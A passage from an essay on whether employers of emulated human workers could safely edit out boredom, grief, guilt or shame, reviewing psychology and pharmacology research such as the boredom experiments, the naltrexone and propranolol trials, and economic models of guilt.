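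To detect the impairment, the firm would have to include rare dangers and watch what the worker did before anyone pointed them out. If one decision in a hundred contained such a danger, the firm would need about 300 decisions to have a 95% chance of including even one. Copying the worker makes a test of that size practical, since 300 copies could each make one decision. But that test would only show whether the worker noticed the danger. To find out whether it learned, the firm would have to let the same copy suffer a loss, keep working, and meet the same danger again.

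## Boredom as a signal to explore and to change goals

Boredom gets people away from activities that are no longer worth their attention, much as fear gets them away from danger. A clerk who has checked four thousand invoices begins to look out of the window, and later begins to read job advertisements. Removing her boredom could be a mistake if she needs it to notice that she could be doing something better. It looks like the easiest of the proposed emotion edits to justify because her employer sees only lost output.

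### Opportunity cost and meaning

Nobody can concentrate on two demanding tasks at once, so working on invoices means putting off other demanding work. Opportunity cost is the economic term for the value of the best alternative a person gives up. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, propose that people feel this cost as mental effort. Their theory competes with the idea that hard thinking uses up some physical resource. According to a forum summary, *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, the theory implies that the same task should feel more boring when something more rewarding is available.

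Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, separate boredom from fatigue. In their account, fatigue reflects the value of pausing to process what one already knows, and boredom reflects the value of exploring. A bored clerk therefore needs a different task rather than a break, and a clerk who lost only the capacity for boredom would still get tired and need breaks.

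The psychologists Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou argue that people are bored when what they are doing seems to lack purpose, and that boredom prompts them to look for something more meaningful. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou similarly thinks boredom pushes people out of situations that don't satisfy them and back towards their own projects, so someone who never felt it could stay in those situations without minding.

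The two accounts predict different things. Suppose the clerk learns that the invoices belong to a children's hospital and that overcharging has cut its budget. If boredom signals a lack of meaning, she should now be less bored, even though her alternatives have not changed. Suppose instead that she learns the team next door has more interesting work. If boredom signals opportunity cost, she should be more bored, even though the invoices matter as much as before.

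Neither account seems complete. A father may be bored watching his baby sleep, which he thinks is important, and then spend an hour happily absorbed in a phone game he thinks is worthless. Opportunity cost explains both cases better than meaning does, but it has trouble explaining why people get bored when there is nothing else to do. *On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) proposes a mechanism that could fit either account. As people get used to an activity, their emotional response to it fades, and boredom prompts them to pursue another goal, even one that might bring unpleasant experiences.

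### When to leave a task

Simple arithmetic shows what a worker could lose without any urge to move on. Suppose a task yields rewards of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on successive steps and then nothing. The worker can switch to a fresh task of the same kind at any time, but switching takes two unrewarded steps.

| Rewards taken before leaving | Total reward | Steps, including the switch | Average per step |
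|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 30 | 7 | 4.29 |

The best policy is to leave after three rewards, while the task is still giving rewards. Over a hundred steps, a worker who does this earns 480, compared with 30 for one who never leaves. The second worker's average is 0.3 per step and keeps falling towards zero.

A worker can find the right moment to leave without feeling anything, by leaving when the next reward would be lower than the average they could earn overall, which is 4.8 here. The worker should stay for the third reward, which is 6, and leave before the fourth, which is 4. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem, which Charnov published in 1976 to describe how animals decide when to leave a patch of food.

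The rule works fairly well even with a poor estimate of the average. A worker that thinks it could earn 7 per step elsewhere leaves after two rewards and averages 4.5 per step. One that thinks it could earn only 1 stays for all five rewards and averages 4.29, about 11% below the best possible. The rule fails badly only if the worker believes it could earn nothing elsewhere, because then it has no reason to leave even when the task yields nothing.

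But a worker who never tries anything new will keep using the old estimate even if better tasks appear next month. A bored person explores the alternatives before she knows how rewarding they are, and updates her estimate by trying them. A computed rule could include regular sampling, such as one hour a week on an unfamiliar task. For the rule to work, the worker must also be able to count the rewards, which she can do with invoiced work but not with a stalled research project.

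### Boredom and the chance to learn

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested whether people get bored when they have nothing left to learn. In the first of three experiments, 25 Princeton students predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points for closer predictions. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could gradually work out. In others, the numbers were completely random, so there was nothing to learn. In the rest, the computer showed each number before the student "predicted" it, which guaranteed a perfect score.

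The students found the games with a guaranteed perfect score the most boring, the random games less boring, and the games they could learn the least boring. Across games, students reported less boredom the more their predictions improved, though improvement accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. All three kinds of game were equally pointless, so a lack of meaning cannot explain why some were more boring than others.

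In the second experiment, students could press a button to abandon a game and start another. Each game could last 100 turns, but nobody played one to the end. Students could earn a bonus of up to $7, and the games that displayed the answer paid best. Yet they stayed longest in the games they could learn, giving up money to escape a task they could do perfectly. Geana and colleagues report 20 participants, but one of their statistical tests implies 24, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

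The third experiment varied what forty students knew they would do after spending 20 minutes choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs. Those who expected to watch an entertaining video rated the choosing task as more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The opportunity cost account predicts this result, but each of those two groups had only ten students.

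Students who were more bored explored more, by trying the option they knew less about, but only in longer games, where they had time to use what they learned. Some of this exploration was deliberate, and some came from choosing less consistently. Boredom did not help the students waiting for the video, because nothing they did in the first task could make it start sooner. Boredom seems to respond to how good the alternatives look, whether or not a person can reach them. A well-designed rule could ignore the alternatives that are out of reach.

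Curiosity also leads people to explore, so it might partly replace boredom after an edit. S.M., the woman without a working amygdala, said curiosity made her want to touch snakes she knew were dangerous. But *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* suggests that curiosity and boredom are separate. In that experiment, people who chose repeatedly between two options came to avoid the one with more monotonous stimulation. This bias was stronger in people who reported more boredom, appeared both in the laboratory and online, and did not seem to come from curiosity. An edited worker that was still curious might investigate new things it encountered but feel no inclination to look for them when it encountered none.

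### Shocks and cruelty

Boredom also leads people to do things they would be better off not doing. In *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014), students spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room with instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock they had already felt. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 18 pressed the button at least once (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women), and one man pressed it 190 times.

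Wilson and colleagues concluded that people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing. In *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014), Fox and colleagues objected that 57% of the students never pressed the shock button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost the whole 15 minutes thinking.

The students who shocked themselves may not have done so out of boredom. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, point out that those students did not rate the 15 minutes as significantly more boring than the others did. Eder's team repeated the experiment four times with 254 people, using shocks adjusted to be slightly painful for each person. In the first experiment, 89% shocked themselves. In the third, participants could also pass the time by pressing a button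 that did nothing, yet 88% still gave themselves at least one shock.

Eder and colleagues think that most people who shocked themselves did so out of curiosity. Their evidence is that the proportion who did so fell from 89% to 80% when people could try every strength of shock beforehand. This is weak evidence because their test treats the 89% as exact. If we allow for chance in both experiments, a fall this large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The typical number of shocks also rose, from 10 to 22. The timing is more convincing. In the two experiments that recorded it, people first pressed a button after less than a minute on average and pressed less often as time went on. If boredom were the main cause, we would expect them to press more often.

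The evidence that boredom makes people cruel is better. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues, 2021) describes surveys of 1,780 people in which those who were often bored in daily life reported more pleasure in hurting others. The researchers found the same link in online trolling, in the military and among parents. They accept that these findings cannot show what causes what, The Psychologist reports, so they also ran four experiments with 4,097 people in which they made some participants bored. The bored participants did more harm than the others when given the chance to kill worms or destroy other participants' pay.

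Boredom's effect on cruelty depended on what else people could do. When bored people had several options, only those with strong sadistic tendencies became crueller, but when they had no alternative, even people with weak tendencies did. The researchers traced the effect partly to a desire for excitement and novelty.

If an emulated supervisor on a quiet night shift had nothing to do but watch other workers and dock their pay, removing its boredom might make it kinder, whereas we would expect removing its compassion to do the opposite. Psychopathic people are prone to boredom and would presumably also do less harm without it. But the supervisor's employer could get much of the same benefit by giving it something to read.

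### Yudkowsky's endless repetition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. He thinks that losing just one of them, such as boredom, could be catastrophic. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again".

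Yudkowsky defines boredom as the desire not to do the same thing over and over. If he meant the feeling of boredom, an employer who removed it from millions of copies would be taking a terrible risk. But a person can have the desire without the feeling. Suppose a doctor offers the auditor a pill that would let her enjoy one perfect afternoon forever and never tire of it. She would probably refuse. Her reason can't be to avoid boredom, because the pill prevents it. She wants other things, such as to see her children grow up or to find out how her current case ends. She values variety, and this guides her choice even when she expects no unpleasant feeling.

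The pill also shows how much Yudkowsky's example has to remove. A mind that cared about its children growing up could not get what it wanted by repeating one afternoon, and nobody can discover the same fact twice. Such a mind would repeat itself forever only if it had lost whatever makes novelty matter in friendship, discovery and everything else, which is far more than the restlessness a clerk feels over a pile of invoices.

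Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds built to maximise some goal would explore only as much as was efficient, then use the best method they had found again and again. He is answering the objection that boredom must be universal, since any mind without it would get stuck and lose out to others. His answer could partly reassure an employer, because it implies that a mind can explore effectively without human boredom. But such a mind would stop looking for anything new once further searching was no longer efficient.

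*Against Against Boredom*, a forum post, defends the feeling of boredom by comparing it to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for the best solution to a problem. A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck, like a walker who won't go downhill and so never leaves a small hill to climb a bigger one. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse step. Boredom may likewise get people to give up something comfortable before they know what will replace it. This account of boredom's purpose is plausible, but simulated annealing is itself a rule that a computer follows, so the comparison also suggests that a rule could replace the feeling.

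Yudkowsky's argument leaves open whether an emulated worker who could no longer feel boredom would keep valuing variety. People may learn to value variety partly by being bored as children. An adult who lost the feeling would presumably keep the value at first, as patients whose frontal damage occurred in adulthood keep the moral rules they learned earlier. Over many years the value might fade, since repetition would never again be unpleasant. Nobody has tested this. An employer could check for such fading by giving edited and unedited copies a free week every year and comparing how they spent it.

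### Routine work, research and oversight

For routine work, the case for the edit is fairly good. Boredom goes with poorer performance, less effort and lower job satisfaction, according to *Psychological time as information* (Zakay, 2014). *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* attributes part of the decline in performance over a long task to boredom, though other causes such as fatigue probably contribute. A firm that processes invoices can count errors, knows what each one costs and can decide when the work is no longer worth doing, so the clerk doesn't need to. Restarting fresh copies would prevent most of the boredom anyway, so the edit is worth its risks only where the worker has to remember earlier customers and cases.

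Research is different because nobody can say what the next month of work will produce. An emulated chemist might spend years looking for a pattern in measurements that contain only noise. The students in Geana's study abandoned random games fairly quickly, though nobody told them there was no pattern. A chemist without boredom would have to reach the same conclusion by reviewing her own progress, and she might never think to do so. Software could check whether her predictions had improved in recent months, but, like boredom, it would also interrupt good projects during slow periods. For research, removing boredom gives up a useful signal in exchange for persistence, which firms can get by choosing patient people to copy.

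The reasons for and against removing boredom are both strongest in oversight work. Suppose an emulated inspector reads the daily safety reports from a chemical plant. In a good year she learns almost nothing from them, but the job is still worth doing because a report might one day show a leak. Boredom would tempt her to skim, so removing it might make the plant safer. But suppose the staff stop taking readings and copy each report from the day before. An inspector who could get bored might complain that the reports were all the same and ask why she was reading them. One who couldn't might read every word attentively, find no dangerous figure, and approve the reports for years.

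The experiments described here used much simpler tasks than research or oversight, so these judgments are inferences. They suggest that a firm should divide the inspector's job. An edited worker could read the reports, while an unedited colleague regularly checked whether reading them was still useful. The firm could also test the edited worker by making a task pointless without announcing it, for example by cancelling a project but letting its data keep arriving. The test would also need to include dull but useful tasks, because otherwise a worker who questioned everything would pass.

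An employer has less reason to check whether the job is still worthwhile for the worker. On Elpidorou's account, boredom reminds people of projects they are neglecting, and some of those projects have nothing to do with work. A clerk who meant to spend two years on invoices and then study music may leave because she can't stand another month. Without boredom, she could still remember the plan and approve of it, but nothing would make her feel that it was time to act on it. Her judgment would have suffered, since she would no longer be serving her own aims, but her employer would see only that she still came to work reliably.

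## Grief, painful memories and the drugs that dampen them

An employer sees grief, like boredom, mainly as lost output. Suppose an emulated clerk has worked beside a friend for six years, and a storage fault destroys the friend along with every backup of her. For months the clerk rereads old messages, loses track of conversations and avoids the project they shared. Her employer could try to stop this by editing her capacity to grieve, so that no death would affect her this way again. It could instead remove the pain from one memory, such as hearing the news, or delete the memory itself.

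Deleting the memory is the least promising of these, because the clerk would grieve as soon as she heard about the death, just as a worker restored from an older copy would. To prevent that, the employer would also have to delete her memories of the friendship and of the six years of shared work that the edit is supposed to preserve.

### What grief is for

The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, traced grief to the way small children react when a parent disappears. A child who cries and searches usually gets the parent back. Adults react to a death in much the same way, even though the dead person cannot come back. The psychologist John Archer likewise regards grief as a by-product of attachment. Bonds that make people miss each other keep families together, but they also cause suffering that achieves nothing when a family member dies.

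Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of emotions, thinks grief may also be useful in itself. A father whose son has drowned in a pond may go over the accident for weeks, work out how he could have prevented it, and fence the pond before his daughter is old enough to reach it. His grief also shows his neighbours that he needs help.

If Archer is right, an employer could in principle remove grief without doing harm, as long as the worker's attachments stayed intact. But in his account and Bowlby's, grief is how attachment works when the other person is gone, so the most direct way to prevent grief is to weaken attachment. A clerk whose attachments had been weakened might not miss her friend after the storage fault, but she also might not have checked the friend's backups beforehand. If Nesse is right, even an edit that removed only grief would do some harm, because the clerk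 would have less reason to find out why the backups failed.

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, expressed a similar worry about drugs that soften memory. It suggested that if we had only happy memories, we might suffer no loss "because we loved feebly". But strong attachment and mild grief can probably exist together. *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, a review of the disorder's diagnosis and treatment, reports that the most common pattern in the years after a loss is a stable, low level of grief. It is hard to believe that most bereaved people cared little for the person who died. Still, nobody knows how to produce this combination of strong attachment and mild grief in someone who doesn't already have it.

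### Naltrexone and craving for the dead

Doctors can diagnose prolonged grief disorder when somebody still yearns intensely for the dead person a year after the death and cannot get on with life. Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021), in *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, estimate that 7–10% of bereaved people meet the criteria. They planned a trial of naltrexone based on the idea that this kind of grief resembles addiction.

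Gang and colleagues reasoned that the brain releases its own opioids during pleasant contact with other people, and that these trigger dopamine release in the reward system, which reinforces the bond. In their account, memories of a person who has died still bring some reward, so the mourner keeps craving that person, much as a drinker craves alcohol. Naltrexone, which doctors already use to treat alcohol and opioid dependence, blocks opioid receptors. The researchers hoped it would make the memories less rewarding and so reduce the craving. They planned to give 48 people either 50 mg of naltrexone a day or a placebo for eight weeks.

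They also expected the drug to "dampen the benefits of social bonding", and planned to measure how close participants felt to living people as well as to the dead. *Impairing Social Connectedness* (2023) objected that this would isolate mourners from the friends and relatives who could help them recover. The objection has some experimental support. In *Opioids and social bonding* (2016), Inagaki, Ray and colleagues gave 31 healthy volunteers naltrexone for four days and a placebo for another four. On the last day of each course, the volunteers read affectionate messages from their friends and families, which the researchers had secretly collected. They reported feeling less connected to other people on naltrexone, both when reading the messages and in their daily diaries.

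The result for the messages comes only from each volunteer's second visit. The researchers found no effect of the drug on the first visit, when the average rating was already close to the top of the scale and an effect was hard to detect. But *Blocking mu-opioid receptors inhibits social bonding in rituals* describes two further studies in which naltrexone weakened people's feelings of bonding during group rituals. Inagaki and colleagues also cite an experiment in which newborn lambs on naltrexone no longer preferred their own mothers to other ewes.

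Other animal research gives a reason to doubt that naltrexone would relieve grief. Young chicks cry when separated from other chicks. Morphine, which activates opioid receptors, made them cry less, while a drug that blocked the receptors made them cry more, even when they were with other chicks. Inagaki and colleagues were testing the theory that losing someone lowers opioid activity and that this drop causes the distress. If so, naltrexone might weaken a mourner's bonds and make her feel worse. Gang and colleagues would be right only if the mourner's memories still triggered enough opioid release to keep the craving going.

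Their trial could have helped to decide this, but it stopped after enrolling nine people. AI Analytics' *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* gives slow recruitment as the reason. The researchers reported only descriptive statistics, according to the copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2020). A second trial, at Texas Tech University, ended with seven patients (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder*). Modesto-Lowe and Kaur (2025), in *Complicated Grief*, still describe naltrexone as a candidate treatment but cite no results for it. So there is decent evidence that the drug weakens bonds with living people, but none that it eases grief.

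*Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, a review of the diagnosis, reports that the antidepressant citalopram did not reduce prolonged grief in a large placebo-controlled trial. A form of talking therapy does work. As Modesto-Lowe and Kaur describe it, the mourner questions unhelpful beliefs about the death, gradually faces reminders she has been avoiding, and takes up activities that matter to her again. The goal is to change her bond with the dead person into one she can live with. The therapy's success is some evidence that grief can become less painful without people caring less.

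### Making a memory unstable

Removing the pain from one memory looks more precise than blocking grief. The idea depends on reconsolidation, in which the brain stores a memory again after recalling it. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. They later played the tone and injected the amygdala with a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The next day, these rats froze much less when they heard the tone. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone first were still afraid, so the drug seemed to affect only a memory that had just been recalled.

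In people, the procedure would begin with someone, such as a man who was in a car crash, recalling the event in detail. If something about the recall is unexpected, the memory becomes unstable for a few hours, and the brain must make new proteins to store it again. Noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain releases under stress, supports this process. Propranolol, a common blood pressure drug, blocks some of noradrenaline's effects, so the brain would store the fear in a weaker form. The man would still know when and where he crashed, but his heart would no longer race when he thought about it.

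Ordinary exposure therapy teaches the man that thinking about the crash is safe, but *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* explains that this new lesson only competes with the old fear, which can return. Disrupting reconsolidation should instead weaken the fear itself.

Merel Kindt and colleagues reported in 2009 that propranolol had dampened a learned fear in healthy volunteers, who had been taught to expect a shock when they saw a certain picture. Frightened people blink harder at a sudden noise, so the researchers measured fear by the strength of the blink. Volunteers who took propranolol and saw the picture again blinked no harder than usual the next day, and the researchers could not revive the fear. The volunteers could still say which picture had gone with the shock. Kindt's laboratory repeated the result several times, and in some of those experiments the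 effect lasted a month.

Later experiments began to fail, including some in the same laboratory. In *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) tested 44 people and found no reduction in fear. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports another failure, although the volunteers in that experiment had learned the fear only weakly. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) also could not reproduce one of the laboratory's earlier results.

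Researchers elsewhere had trouble too. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, people on propranolol showed less fear of a picture they had seen again than of one they had not. A comparison with the placebo group showed that this was because they had become more afraid of the second picture, not because the drug had reduced their fear of the first. In *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) found that the drug reduced fear only temporarily.

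Defenders of the theory can say that in the failed experiments the memory never became unstable. Recalling a memory might not open it to change if the recall holds no surprises or too many. But nobody can yet tell from outside whether a person's memory has become unstable, so defenders can easily use this explanation for any failure. An employer with an emulation might be able to have a programmer look for the change in the simulated cells. The model would have to include the chemistry of protein production, though, and current models leave out much simpler chemistry.

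### Trials with trauma patients

Alain Brunet, a psychologist at McGill University, has led much of the work on patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a terrible event. According to *Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD*, his first trial had only 19 patients, nine of whom took propranolol after recalling the event. A week later, those nine had weaker physical reactions when they imagined it.

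The main trial came ten years later. In *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, Brunet and colleagues (2018) gave 60 adults with long-standing PTSD either propranolol or a placebo once a week for six weeks. Ninety minutes after each dose, the patients spent 10 to 20 minutes rereading an account of their traumatic event. NEJM Journal Watch reports that symptoms improved by 38% with propranolol and 24% with the placebo, and that patients had kept most of the gains at 26 weeks.

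Patients who recalled the event on a placebo improved nearly two thirds as much as those on propranolol. Only 15 people in each group completed the full treatment, half of those who began. Because every patient recalled the event, the trial cannot show that propranolol worked by blocking reconsolidation. The drug might instead have kept patients calm enough to face their memories.

Other trials of propranolol have had mixed results. Wood and colleagues found no significant benefit in combat veterans, whether or not they recalled their trauma. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* found no significant benefit when people with a severe fear of dentists took the drug around the time of treatment. In a trial in Nepal, propranolol with recall sessions seemed to help people with PTSD about as much as an antidepressant. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention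 and treatment* reports that nobody in either group still scored above the threshold for PTSD after 26 weeks. The trial had no placebo group, so we don't know how many would have recovered anyway.

An earlier review, *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, combined the drug studies on phobias and trauma and found an average benefit of 0.71 standard deviations, which would put a typical treated patient ahead of about three quarters of untreated ones. But the figure relied heavily on a single study from Kindt's laboratory. As of 2026, combining propranolol with recall of the memory may well help some people with PTSD, but the original claim that one dose can remove the fear from a memory and leave the facts intact has not proved dependable.

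### Dull memory and dull conscience

The President's Council objected to such drugs even if they worked. It asked readers to imagine a man who sees a murder and immediately takes propranolol. Later he can describe the killing without distress, and he comes to think that "it wasn't so terrible". The Council argued that people judge how bad an event was partly by how they feel when they remember it, so a man who remembers a murder without distress may slowly stop judging it to be terrible. It worried even more about people who dull the memory of their own acts, such as a soldier who takes the drug after killing and before killing again. It also foresaw that some employers might make chemical desensitisation part of the "job description".

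The Council was mainly discussing drugs that people take around the time of the event, before the brain has stored the memory. In one experiment it describes, volunteers who took propranolol an hour before hearing a tragic story found it very sad, but two weeks later they remembered it no better than other people remembered a dull version. The drug had therefore made them lose details as well as feeling. This matters for an emulated worker who witnesses an accident, because investigators will want the details.

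Adam Kolber, a law professor, replied to the Council in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006). He thinks many of its worries depend on giving natural memory a special status without good reason. He accepts that the law may need to regulate the drugs, for example when a memory is evidence in a trial. But he argues that people have a strong interest in controlling their own minds, which entitles them to some freedom over what they remember and how.

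Kolber is right that natural memory is a poor standard. A woman who panics at every car horn after a crash does not understand traffic more accurately than her neighbours. But his argument from freedom supports using the drug only when the person taking it chooses to. It gives an employer no right to dampen a worker's memories, and a worker who would lose her job by refusing has not chosen very freely. The argument also leaves open whether the drug would change her conscience.

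The Online Ethics Center summarises a disagreement between philosophers over painful memories. Hurley argued that these memories can give soldiers a "sting of conscience" that helps them and their communities recover from war. Rosenberg doubted that moral judgments rest on emotional memories. Evidence from the patients whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood partly supports Rosenberg's doubt, since they still condemned ordinary wrongs although they felt little emotion.

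Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, tested how propranolol affects moral judgment. They gave 40 healthy volunteers either a single 40 mg dose or a placebo. An hour and a half later, the volunteers read 20 of the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had given to patients with vmPFC damage, and rated how acceptable the harmful act was. Volunteers on propranolol found direct, physical harm less acceptable than the placebo group did, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers had expected reducing bodily arousal to make people accept more harm. The two groups did not differ in their ratings of less direct harm or in their stated willingness to do the harmful acts themselves.

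The result counts against the simple idea that bodily arousal stops people from approving of harm. It is not very secure, because it only just reached statistical significance and the researchers had excluded three outlying scores from the placebo group. *Psychopharmacology of moral and social judgments*, a thesis on the same line of research, adds that a drug that increases noradrenaline's effects did not produce the opposite change.

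Volunteers who took propranolol gave stricter answers to moral dilemmas, but this may not reflect a stronger conscience. Terbeck and colleagues suggest that the drug makes people more averse to harming others, as citalopram seemed to in Crockett's experiments. But the propranolol group also gave fewer undecided ratings (29%, compared with 41% on placebo) and, unlike the placebo group, did not slow down for the harder dilemmas. They may have thought less about the people the harm would save. Propranolol also weakens the amygdala's response to emotional pictures, and van Honk's patients with partial amygdala damage gave strict answers too, refusing to sacrifice one person even to save thousands.

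The experiment tests only part of the Council's worry. The volunteers judged imaginary acts while the drug was working, but the Council feared what would happen months later to someone who remembered his own cruelty without pain. A fairer test would dampen people's memories of something they regretted doing, such as cheating a partner in a game for money, and then give them a chance to do it again. If the Council is right, people who took the drug should cheat more than people who took a placebo.

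### Workers who lose colleagues or copies

Dampening one memory would suit an emulated worker who had watched something horrible and kept reliving it. The firm could save her state beforehand, which would preserve her full testimony and let her undo the edit if she regretted it. That answers part of the Council's concern about witnesses, but somebody would have to run the saved copy to hear the testimony, and that copy would still be in distress. The edit would be much harder to defend if the worker had caused the harm herself, because the memory might keep her from doing it again.

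It would do little for the grieving clerk. The experiments concern fear of a picture or a single event, but her grief is attached to thousands of memories, from her friend's jokes to the way they divided the invoices. A programmer who tried to remove the pain from all of them would almost certainly change what the friendship meant to her.

The loss of a copy may be harder to bear the longer the copies have lived apart. If the firm copies the clerk in the morning and deletes the copy that evening, the original has lost somebody who shared all but one day of her memories, and she may hardly grieve. Two copies who have spent three years in different offices have different friends, skills and secrets, and if one is deleted, the other might mourn her as people mourn a twin. A firm that regularly deleted long-running copies would have an obvious motive to remove grief from the rest, and doing so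 would also remove one of the few reasons its workers had to object to the deletions.

I would therefore put the capacity to grieve among the riskier things to edit, mostly because of naltrexone's effects on relationships with living people. A firm that tried anyway should check more than whether the edited clerk worked steadily after a death. Before anybody died, it should also check whether she would still give up her free time to help a friend in trouble, and compare her with an unedited copy.

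Leave would be safer, and an emulation could take it quickly. If the firm ran the clerk at a hundred times normal speed, she could have six months to grieve in less than two days. She would need friends running at the same speed, since everyone else would seem almost frozen to her. Without them she would grieve alone, which is the outcome that worried the critics of the naltrexone trial.

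## Guilt and shame as enforcers of moral conduct

The bereaved clerk may feel guilt as well as grief. Perhaps she had promised to check her friend's backups and kept putting it off. She might now apologise to the friend's family and spend her evenings checking everybody else's backups. An employer who wanted her to concentrate on invoices could remove both emotions. Shulman, Hanson and Caplan do not propose this, but an edit aimed at another emotion might remove guilt by accident. S.M., for example, reported no fear in her diary, and also no guilt or shame.

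Guilt makes wrongdoing unpleasant for the wrongdoer even when nobody else knows about it. If many people stay honest for that reason, a firm whose workers could not feel guilt would need some other way to keep them honest.

### Guilt about an act and shame about oneself

The psychologist June Tangney distinguishes guilt, which is feeling bad about something one did, from shame, which is feeling that one is a bad person. People can often make up for an act, so guilt leads them to apologise or repair the damage. They find it much harder to change who they are, so shame leads them to avoid others or lash out. *When style meets strategy* notes that more recent researchers see the two emotions as overlapping, with effects that depend on the situation.

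Daniel Sznycer and colleagues have a rival account of shame, in which it warns people that an act would make others value them less. *The evolution of shame and its display* explains that the warning should depend on how badly others would react and how likely they are to find out. Suppose the auditor's colleagues would lower their opinion of her by 80 points out of 100 if they knew she had taken a bribe, and there is a 5% chance they will find out. Her expected loss is 4 points. On this view, hiding is a sensible response to a threat, but shame should weaken as the risk of discovery falls.

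*Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* repeated an earlier study. Some people rated how ashamed they would feel in 29 scenarios, and others rated how much less they would think of the person involved. The average ratings rose and fell together (r = 0.73). *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* found a similar match among acts that were about equally disgraceful, in India and the United States. The results fit the theory that shame tracks how much less others would think of a person. But people might simply be ashamed of whatever they think is wrong, and others in their society mostly agree about what is wrong. The ratings also don't test whether shame weakens when discovery is unlikely.

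Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of guilt and shame on the same choice. According to Neuroscience News, participants made estimates in a group, and a wrong estimate by anyone led to an electric shock for a victim. The researchers varied the strength of the shock and how many of the others had also been wrong, then let the participant decide how much money to give the victim. They expected guilt to depend more on the victim's pain, and shame more on the participant's share of the blame. Guilt led to compensation more reliably than shame did. The participants did not know that the victim was fictional and the other players were working with the researchers.

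### The inequity formula

Economists often study guilt without asking anyone about feelings. They use a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe how people react to unequal payoffs. If a player receives x and another person receives y, the player's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for the player, is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second subtracts α (alpha) times any shortfall relative to the other person, and the third subtracts β (beta) times any excess over them. Economists treat α as a measure of envy and β as a measure of guilt.

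Suppose the auditor plays the dictator game, in which she divides $10 between herself and a stranger who has to accept her decision. An equal split gives her a utility of 5 whatever her β is. If she keeps everything, she is $10 ahead of the stranger, so her utility is 10 − 10β. That is 7 with a β of 0.3, so she keeps everything, but only 4 with a β of 0.6, so she divides the money equally.

Each extra dollar she keeps comes out of the stranger's share, so it adds $1 to her payoff and $2 to the gap between them, which makes it worth 1 − 2β to her. She should therefore keep every dollar if β is below 0.5 and stop at an equal split if it is above 0.5. The formula cannot explain why many people give away $2 or $3.

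Envy can lead a responder in the ultimatum game to reject an unfair offer. Suppose the proposer keeps $8 and offers her $2, and let α measure how much she minds each dollar by which she falls behind. Accepting is then worth 2 − 6α to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she should reject the offer if α is above one third. Since this choice depends on envy rather than guilt, a person can reject unfair offers and still feel no guilt about making them.

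### Guilt after frontal damage

Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients*, used dictator, ultimatum and trust games to estimate sensitivity to envy (α) and guilt (β) in six people with vmPFC damage. The patients gave away less than other people and were less trustworthy with money sent to them. Across all the games, they were unusually insensitive to guilt in the model. They had normal expectations of how others would behave, and their choices were no more random than other people's, so neither misunderstanding nor carelessness easily explains their selfishness.

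In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2013), Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino tested ten other patients. The patient and an investor each started one trust game with €9, and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. The patients returned €4.10 on average, compared with €5.72 for healthy people. The investors had sent the patients an average of €4.80, so on average they lost money by trusting them.

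A player with a β above 0.5 would have returned twice what the investor sent, leaving both with the same amount. Those returns would have averaged €9.60, so even the healthy players were far less generous than the formula predicts for anyone with much guilt. People with damage elsewhere in the brain returned €4.97, which was not reliably different from what either of the other groups returned. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that vmPFC damage in particular makes people repay less.

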